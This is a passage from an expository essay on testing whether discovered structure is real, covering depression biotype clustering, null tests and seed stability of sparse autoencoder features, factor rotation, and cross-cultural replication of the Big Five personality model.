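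In the real data, three clusters scored best on two common indices: the variance ratio, which Drysdale and colleagues had used, and the silhouette index, which compares the distances within clusters with the distances between them. But the single cloud often scored equally well, with p-values of 0.45 for the variance ratio and 0.19 for the silhouette index. The variance ratio is always highest at some number of clusters, so finding that number doesn't show that clusters exist.

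Drysdale and colleagues may still be right about their own patients. The Dutch patients were less severely ill. On a standard depression questionnaire, 30% were not actively depressed when scanned and another 34% had only mild symptoms. The Dutch study also used a different symptom scale and scans from four sites. All of this could have hidden a real relationship. The failure to reject a single cloud also doesn't prove that there is only one, since 187 patients may be too few to detect overlapping clusters.

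Dinga and colleagues' stronger argument is that the procedure can produce near-perfect correlations and a "best" number of clusters from data with no relationship and no clusters, so those two results in the original study were weak evidence. The study also had some better evidence. When Drysdale and colleagues assigned new patients to types using only their brain scans, the types had similar symptom profiles to those in the first group. Dinga and colleagues accepted that this would not happen without some real relationship between connectivity and symptoms. That relationship could still be continuous, without distinct types.

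### The reply

Several of the original researchers replied in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, preprint 2018, journal version 2019). They conceded that they had not extensively tested the stability of the canonical correlations in the earlier work. They reanalyzed data from the same 220 patients and reported that the correlations were significant and held up in data left out of the fitting, although the method overfitted as they added more connectivity measures.

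They reduced the overfitting with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Without this penalty, the method can give two nearly identical brain measures large weights of opposite sign to fit a chance pattern in the sample. According to Grosenick and colleagues, the penalty increased the correlations in the left-out data and made the selection of measures more stable.

They also found that the results depended on scan quality, how researchers processed the scans, and the mix of patients. To examine the difference from the Dutch results, they analyzed another 184 patients, who had a similar range of diagnoses to the Dutch sample and were scanned on four machines. Such a mixed sample could well weaken a real correlation.

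The reply gives reasonable support for a link between brain connectivity and symptoms in patients with severe depression, but weaker support for the biotypes, because better correlations do not show that the patients fall into four groups. The two papers are compatible if connectivity is related to symptoms in some patients, but much less strongly than the original correlations suggested, and the number of types is still unknown.

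### Other biotypes

In 2016 Brett Clementz and colleagues in the B-SNIP consortium, a group of American researchers who study psychosis, used cognitive tests, eye-movement tasks and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to sort people into three psychosis biotypes. The biotypes cut across the diagnoses of schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychosis. The researchers started with a panel of laboratory measures instead of tens of thousands of brain connections, so they had far less opportunity to select chance correlations. But they also used k-means, so the biotypes need a test like the one Dinga and colleagues applied to their clusters.

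*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi and colleagues, 2024) likewise used a few measures, chosen on theoretical grounds, from scans taken at rest and during tasks. It compared how patients of different biotypes responded to three antidepressants, a behavioural treatment and usual care. Patients with unusually strong connectivity in circuits active at rest did better than others with the behavioural treatment, and those with low connectivity in an attention circuit did worse. Patients with an overactive cognitive control circuit did better on the antidepressant venlafaxine.

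Choosing measures by theory removes the selection step that inflated the earlier correlations, but some results could still be due to chance, because several biotypes and five treatments allow many comparisons. Tozzi and colleagues advised caution because they knew of no earlier study that had found biotypes this way.

Later studies have found different numbers of depression subtypes. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, reported on a study of 1,148 patients and 1,079 healthy people that found two. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) found three in each of two datasets, using an algorithm that set the number automatically. Finding three in both datasets is better evidence than finding three in one, but the algorithm could also divide two similar continuous distributions into three parts each. The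 totals could differ between studies because the patients and measures differed, or because each method divides a continuous range in its own way.

A biotype can be useful without forming a natural cluster. *A cognitive neural circuit biotype of depression showing functional and behavioral improvement* describes a trial of magnetic stimulation in which the researchers classified patients by whether they had poor connectivity and poor cognitive control before treatment. Patients with both problems showed early improvement in both. This finding needs a different null comparison, an untreated group chosen in the same way, because people chosen for unusually low scores tend to score higher on a second test even without treatment.

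### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to SAEs. They usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds the activations and by whether people or language models can describe its features. A null test measures these scores when the network has learned nothing or when parts of the SAE are random.

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several of the tested settings, the overall scores were similar to those for trained transformers. They conclude that such scores do not necessarily distinguish computations the network has learned from structure present without training.

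A random transformer still gives every occurrence of a token the same starting list of numbers, and its layers mix these lists without erasing all the differences between them. An SAE could therefore learn a feature that is active on the word "river". A reader would be right to call it a river feature, but it would reflect the text and the random starting numbers, not anything the network had learned about rivers.

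The two sets of features can also differ even when their average scores are similar. Both networks might have many features for single words, while only the trained network has features for abstract ideas. To use the random network as a null test for a particular feature, a researcher would have to check whether the random network produces a similar one.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

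Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they trained these directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the thresholds for activity and the decoder.

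They compared these baselines with normal SAEs on several measures. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, and a separate copy used the description to guess which of 100 other texts would activate it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline. They also used probing to test whether the single most relevant feature could identify a concept such as sentiment, and causal editing to test whether changing features could alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

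The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Random guessing would score 0.50 on probing.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

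Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs, but "close" would be fairer. In their summary, the baselines score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while trained SAEs score 0.72 on both. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did that well on both tests. Across two models, three layers and several baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

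The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the other two layers, every version, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The random versions were close to the trained ones there mainly because none of their edits had much effect.

The baseline that kept its directions near random ones can still learn a good deal about the network's activations. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting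 point from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 to the feature, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore depend only weakly on how far the directions can move, but even the stricter limit leaves room for learning.

Fixing the decoder completely is a cleaner test, but the version in the table still used some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same spread and correlations as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly from all possible ones, the variance explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43, but the probing score was still 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. They suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will align with a concept by chance. However, the encoder was trained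 in both versions, so training could still determine when each feature was active.

### Finding features that are known to be there

A null test shows only whether a method reports structure that is absent. To test whether SAEs find structure that is present, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions from a known dictionary of 3,200. They set the SAEs to the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

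An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real language models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features, but another design explained about 67% of the variance while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200.

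The failure rate on artificial data may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues expect real networks to be harder because they made the true features in their data independent of each other, and real features probably aren't. But the artificial features interfered with each other more, because one was active for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the SAEs in the table. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the easier version of the task was possible, but TopK had no comparable advantage over its random baselines on the real model.

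Together these experiments undermine the common argument that an SAE has found the network's own features if it scores well on reconstruction and interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the metrics, not passing a verdict on SAEs. The results leave open whether a particular feature is real, because an average over a dictionary can hide a few excellent features among many poor ones. A researcher who wants to defend one feature should compare its score with the best scores among a similar number of baseline features, because the best feature in a large dictionary may score well by chance.

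### Searching thousands of features

A researcher who searches a dictionary for features related to a particular behaviour can easily select some that match only by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of which is related to lying. If the researcher tests each for a difference between true and false statements and accepts every p-value below 0.01, about 164 will pass by chance (16,384 × 0.01). The researcher could then read the texts that activate these features most strongly and find plausible explanations for several of the features.

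One solution is to require a much smaller p-value. Dividing 0.01 by 16,384 gives a threshold of about 0.0000006, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 1%. But this threshold will miss many real relationships. If the aim is to produce a list for further study, a few mistakes may be acceptable, and the researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false hits among the features on the list. If 400 features passed the original 0.01 threshold and about 164 of them were false hits, the proportion would be 41%.

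The knockoff method controls this rate by giving every feature an artificial competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to an SAE from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAE had 32,768 features, and the outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The method works as follows:

1. For each feature, the program generates a "knockoff", a column of artificial strengths. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but the program makes them without using the sentiment labels, so they contain no extra information about sentiment.
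2. A single model then predicts sentiment from all the features and knockoffs together. Each feature gets a score W, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
3. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores above t.
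4. The program chooses the smallest t for which that number, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of features above t. It then selects the features above t.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features on 4,096 sentences and selected 129, with a threshold of 0.158. The 10% limit means that at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 10%. Reducing the 32,768 features to 512 did not bias this test the way selection biased the biotype correlations, because Enkhbayar chose the features by activity, without looking at sentiment.

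The 10% guarantee depends on generating good knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution, but SAE features are usually zero on most inputs, so the guarantee is only approximate here. The selected list could also change with a different random set of knockoffs.

Enkhbayar concludes that the 383 rejected features are noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't show this because it limits false inclusions, not omissions. It can reject a feature that carries information about sentiment if another feature carries the same information, or if the effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences. It could also correctly reject a feature that is active on French text, which isn't noise but carries no information about whether a review is positive. Selection shows only that a feature helps to predict the labels, not that the language model uses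 it to judge sentiment.

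## Checking whether the same data always give the same components

A researcher who has ruled out chance may still get different components on every run. Several sets of components can fit the data equally well, and a program that starts from random numbers can stop at a different solution each time. Factor analysts ran into the first problem in the 1930s, and people who fit topic models and SAEs face both.

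### Rotation and simple structure

Gould used rotation to make a general factor disappear, but rotation can also create one. Suppose two verbal tests each load 0.7 on one factor and zero on another, while two mathematical tests each load zero on the first factor and 0.7 on the second. Tests in the same pair then correlate at 0.7² = 0.49, and tests in different pairs don't correlate at all. If an analyst turns both axes by 45 degrees, all four tests load 0.495 on the first axis. On the second axis, the verbal tests load 0.495 and the mathematical tests −0.495. The predicted correlations are still 0.495² + 0.495² = 0.49 within a pair and 0.495² − 0.495² = 0 between pairs.

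This works for any number of tests and any angle. A model with uncorrelated factors predicts the correlations from ΛΛᵀ, the matrix of loadings multiplied by its transpose. Rotating the axes multiplies Λ by a rotation matrix R, and because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. The predicted correlations stay the same, so testing more people would not help the analyst choose between the two solutions.

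The turned solution contains what looks like a general factor, with equal positive loadings on every test, although verbal and mathematical scores are unrelated in these data. Spearman had better evidence for g than this, because all his measures correlated positively. But positive correlations don't fix the position of the axes either. Spearman in effect ran his main axis through the middle of all the tests and treated most of the remaining variation as specific to each test. Thurstone turned the axes towards groups of similar tests and interpreted the result as several primary abilities. With the same number of factors, both positions fit equally well, so the correlations could not settle the dispute.

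Thurstone's rule of simple structure selects the original axes here because half of their loadings are zero. Thurstone also tested the rule on a set of boxes, where he already knew the answer. He calculated about twenty measures of the boxes, such as the area of a side or the length of a diagonal, and recovered length, width and height by applying the rule.

The rule worked on the boxes because several measures depended on only one or two dimensions. If every measure had mixed all three, no placement of the axes would have produced many zeros. A psychologist doesn't know whether mental tests are like Thurstone's measures. A psychologist can also create a tidy axis by including several nearly identical vocabulary tests. Simple structure therefore makes the choice of axes less arbitrary, but doesn't prove that the axes correspond to separate abilities.

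The sparsity penalty in an SAE has a similar role. If the axes were rotated, an activation that lies along one axis would need two active features, which would increase the penalty. This choice of axes is based on the assumption that the network's own units are rarely active together.

### Factor scores and feature strengths

Even after an analyst has fixed the loadings, the data don't determine each person's standing on the factor. One pupil's scores on four tests give four equations with five unknowns: her standing on the factor and the unexplained part of each score. Psychologists call this factor-score indeterminacy.

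For four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the best estimate of the factor correlates with it at 0.89. Two sets of pupils' standings on the factor could both satisfy the model exactly but correlate with each other at only 0.57, so they could rank the same pupils quite differently. (If the best estimate correlates with the factor at ρ, the lowest possible correlation between two such sets is 2ρ² − 1.) Adding more tests with high loadings reduces the problem.

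SAEs avoid this problem because the encoder calculates each feature's strength directly from the activation. The encoder doesn't change after training, so the same input always gives the same strengths. But another training run may produce a different encoder and dictionary.

### Topic models from different starting points

Programs that fit topic models usually begin with random topics and improve them step by step. They stop when no small change improves the fit, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. Such a stopping point is called a local mode, and different starting points can lead to different local modes. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) discusses this problem.

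*Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) measured how much topics changed between runs on the same collection of *New York Times* articles. It ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a related method that builds word counts from non-negative topics, 100 times each with seven topics. With ten words per topic, the average difference between the word lists of two runs was as high as 0.47 for LDA and 0.31 for NMF, where 0 means identical lists. The runs also grouped the articles differently. Average agreement between groupings was 0.78 for one method and 0.66 for the other, where 1 means identical groups.

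In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) compared LDA with four newer topic models based on neural networks. They mainly varied the settings a user has to choose, but also ran tests that changed only the seed. LDA was the most stable. In their example from ten runs on Wikipedia articles, its weather topic always began with words like "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane", and the two least similar lists shared nine of their ten words. One neural model's weather topic began with similar words in one run, but in another its top words included "dvorak", "conventionally" and "southeastward".

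LDA was less stable than the other method in one comparison and more stable in the second, so its stability is best judged against the alternatives. Few researchers had checked stability. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that proposed new neural topic models and found none that compared the models on it.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

To compare two SAEs, a researcher first has to pair up their features, because the same feature may be number 12 in one SAE and number 9,000 in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at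 least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared just 42% of their features. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. For two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%, again with only the seed changed.

Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. Yet its similarity to the feature it was paired with in another SAE was only 0.10. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur, and a single run can miss features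 that people would find meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. They counted a feature as having a match in another SAE if that SAE contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about three quarters of the other 95 SAEs. Most features had matches in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of them, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

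They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of those features could still score well, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Rerunning the SAE therefore revealed a difference that the description scores had not shown.

The runs in such an experiment have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for its whole Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, which may explain why other researchers found so many matching features between adjacent layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) argues that SAEs of one design, which had seemed unusually stable, agreed because they had started from the same point. Even runs with different seeds usually use the same text in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues warn in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that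 this probably makes the runs' features easier to match.

### How similar two features have to be

Psychologists compare factors from two analyses with the congruence coefficient, which they usually name after the American psychologist Ledyard Tucker. If x and y are the two lists of loadings, it is:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

This is the same formula as cosine similarity, but psychologists usually require much higher values than the 0.7 threshold common for SAEs. Under a widely used guideline from 2006, two factors count as equal at 0.95 or above, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate only fair similarity.

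One reason for the stricter standard is that loadings on a general factor are usually all positive, which raises the coefficient even when the factors differ. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one factor and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on another, they rank in opposite order by loading, but the coefficient is still 0.94.

The similarity expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical similarity of about 1/√n, ignoring sign. With ten tests that is 0.32, and random loadings reach 0.7, positive or negative, between 1% and 2% of the time. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a typical similarity is 0.04, and even the best match among 16,384 random directions would be only about 0.14. Lim and colleagues checked this with real dictionaries by randomly rotating one of two, which kept all the angles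 within it but destroyed its relation to the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7 in such a space is therefore not due to chance, but the two features aren't identical. Their directions are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Feature A could match B, and B could match C, even if A and C were at right angles.

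Checking when the features are active gives better evidence. Lim and colleagues found that the activation strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Most of their matched features were thus responding to the same text, although this doesn't show that later layers use them in the same way.

### Why the reported figures differ

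Researchers also summarise the similarities in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each feature to its nearest counterpart, the fraction of features whose counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that also pass Paulo and Belrose's encoder test. These measures can give very different impressions. For example, the average is 0.65 whether half the features match at 1.0 and half at 0.3 or all of them match at 0.65, but half the features exceed 0.7 in the first case and none do in the second.

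The choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest counterparts seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose tried both and got nearly the same results with each, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

The SAE's design has a large effect. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every dictionary. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features.

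| SAE design | Active features | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design was the most stable but rebuilt the activations least accurately. Allowing more active features made TopK less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on the even smaller Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but only 3% were stable when 256 could. Many features in the 256 setting were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

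The effects of model and dictionary size are less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models and larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary reduced the share of unstable features in layer 4 of GPT-2 from 22% to 9%, but increased it in layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%. Gemma-2-2B, the largest model they tested, had the fewest unstable features in most comparisons. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but on GPT-2 the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

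The figures of 30% for Llama and 75% for GPT-2 don't show that GPT-2's features are more real, because the two measurements used different layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

### Stable features and stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the descriptions of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while those of stable features more often involved phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To allow for this, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

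However, an average over ordinary text can hide the importance of a rare feature. A feature that is active only when a user asks about a particular poison would barely change the average, even if it mattered a lot in those conversations.

The unstable features were not simply noise. Two SAEs could return different features that span the same subspace, meaning the set of all points that can be built by combining those features' directions. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point on a flat map using different axes, one measuring distance north and east and the other measuring distance north-east and north-west.

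Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions. They made 80 features whose directions had no special relation to each other and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each feature they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The plane itself was recognisable across runs. The data did contain those 20 features, so a learned feature that fails to recur may still correspond to something in the network.

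In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as for its own. This supports the same explanation, but less strongly than the artificial case, because the unstable features were spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes could produce unstable features.

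Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the directions. A score combining crowding with five other statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Researchers could use such a score to choose features for closer study without training many SAEs, but they would need to calibrate it on at least one model with several runs.

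### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary can change what counts as one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two on Gemma-2-2B. They called a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be divided further.

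The researchers first added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had supplied missing information. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new feature duplicated it. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in the SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. For Gemma the researchers used a threshold of 0.4, so the standard for a match varied even within one paper.

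Other features in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. In the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with the six separate colours and shapes needs two features, each with strength 1, to represent a blue square, so the penalty is 2α. If the six directions are at right angles, a dictionary with the nine combinations needs only one feature, with strength 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41α. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the nine combinations than for the six directions the network uses.

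Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 features from a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four entries for each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

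This is reasonable evidence that many large-dictionary features can be divided. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and an SAE will return parts from almost any set of directions. A null test on directions that aren't composed of such parts would make the result more convincing. Even a successful division wouldn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

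### The case for requiring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are across runs. If features change with the seed, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to interpret the whole dictionary again after each run. Researchers who plan to steer a model or remove a bias by changing a feature also assume that the feature is well defined.

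Song and colleagues think high consistency is achievable. In one experiment, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80 when their features were paired one-to-one. The average was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with higher similarity also had more similar descriptions. They had chosen the settings that gave the highest consistency, so TopK SAEs with other settings may be less consistent.

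They ranked TopK above the standard ReLU design, the reverse of the order in the table. This may be partly because their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which pulled down the average. The disagreement makes it hard to recommend one design for its stability alone.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. The conditions are perfect reconstruction, a fixed limit on the number of active features, a dictionary in which no two sparse combinations give the same activation, and enough suitable data. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the theorem uses a set of more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real SAE will find a unique dictionary.

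The main objection is that several dictionaries can be equally valid. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between runs for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, and describes the results as "different but equally valid decompositions". Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) likewise show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE can represent a curved concept with different groups of features. Similarly, when Song and colleagues used a dictionary with twice as many features as their artificial data, the average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because different runs could choose different good matches for the same true feature.

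This objection is convincing for reconstruction, since both surveyors can locate every point on the map, but it doesn't justify a claim about one particular axis. A researcher who says that a single direction represents honesty should expect to find that direction again, or explain why another run found a different one. If only the subspace recurs, the researcher can still make claims about the subspace as a whole.

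Consistency can also be too easy to achieve. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. It normally returns the same components from the same data because it doesn't depend on a random start. Its first component often looks like a general factor, but Thurstone could still have objected to the position of the axis.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried a different way to make SAEs more consistent. They pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed similarly on other tests, doing better on some and worse on others. During the training, however, some features drifted towards directions that recurred less often, apparently because those directions helped rebuild the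 activations.

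## Checking whether components return in other samples and other models

A component that appears every time the analysis is rerun may still be specific to the people or network the data came from. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis on new people or models. Psychologists have done this most extensively with personality, and they disagree about whether people everywhere differ along the same few dimensions.

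### From trait words to the Big Five

The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to experience. Psychologists first found them through the lexical approach, which assumes that people have words for all the differences in personality that matter to them. Researchers collected English adjectives such as "talkative" and "careless", asked people to rate themselves or others on each, and ran factor analyses on the ratings. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that later researchers added material from personality questionnaires and arrived at five very similar dimensions, which are called the Five-Factor Model.

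Other analyses find six factors. The psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee compared lexical studies in several languages and proposed the HEXACO model, named after Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness. One question used to measure honesty-humility is whether people would steal a million dollars if they could never be caught. The two models also group some traits differently. A quick temper mostly counts as neuroticism in the Big Five but as low agreeableness in HEXACO. The dispute is therefore partly about rotation and partly about the number of factors. The results also depend on the word list, because a list with few adjectives for honesty can't produce a separate honesty factor.

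### The Tsimane

Most studies that found the Big Five abroad used educated city dwellers, often students. *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) tested the model on the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, so a Tsimane research assistant read 43 items aloud to 632 adults from 28 villages. These adults had an average of 1.2 years of schooling and answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings. Another sample of 430 adults rated their spouses.

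The researchers rotated the Tsimane factors to match those of 2,793 American students as closely as possible and then calculated congruence. It averaged 0.62 for the self-ratings and 0.56 for the spouse ratings, below their benchmark of 0.90. Rotation towards a target produces some congruence even from meaningless loadings. By a rough calculation, five random factors with 43 items would average about 0.3 after this rotation.

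Gurven and colleagues instead saw two main factors, one combining sociable and agreeable traits and the other involving hard work and perseverance. Both reappeared in the spouse ratings, with congruences of 0.89 and 0.91, but even the number of factors is uncertain. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, 2018), which Gurven and von Rueden co-wrote, interpreted Tsimane ratings as evidence for a single general factor.

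### Can poor measurement hide the structure?

Defenders of the Big Five reply that the Tsimane may have the five dimensions even though the questionnaire failed to show them. Translation is one possible reason. The Tsimane language has no word for "enthusiasm", and people who called themselves "talkative" also tended to call themselves "reserved", probably because they took "reserved" to mean "modest".

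Response style can also distort correlations. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, which psychologists call acquiescence. Suppose "talkative" and "quiet" load 0.6 and −0.6 on extraversion, so that they should correlate at −0.36. If both also load 0.5 on acquiescence, the correlation becomes −0.36 + 0.25 = −0.11, and the two opposites look almost unrelated. Two otherwise unrelated items that each load 0.5 on acquiescence would correlate at 0.25.

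Gurven and colleagues checked several of these explanations. Correcting for acquiescence left the average congruence at 0.60, and congruence was no higher among people with schooling (0.58) than among those without (0.63). Removing the reverse-worded items raised congruence the most, to 0.76. The wording therefore probably caused some of the poor fit, but the remaining items still didn't reproduce the five factors.

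Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence for the defenders in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (WEIRD means Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They compared 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries with data from 198,356 people in 14 of these countries who had chosen to take a personality test online. On the same 15 items, congruence with American data averaged 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 online. All 15 items grouped with their intended traits in only two of 23 surveys, but in 10 of the 14 online samples.

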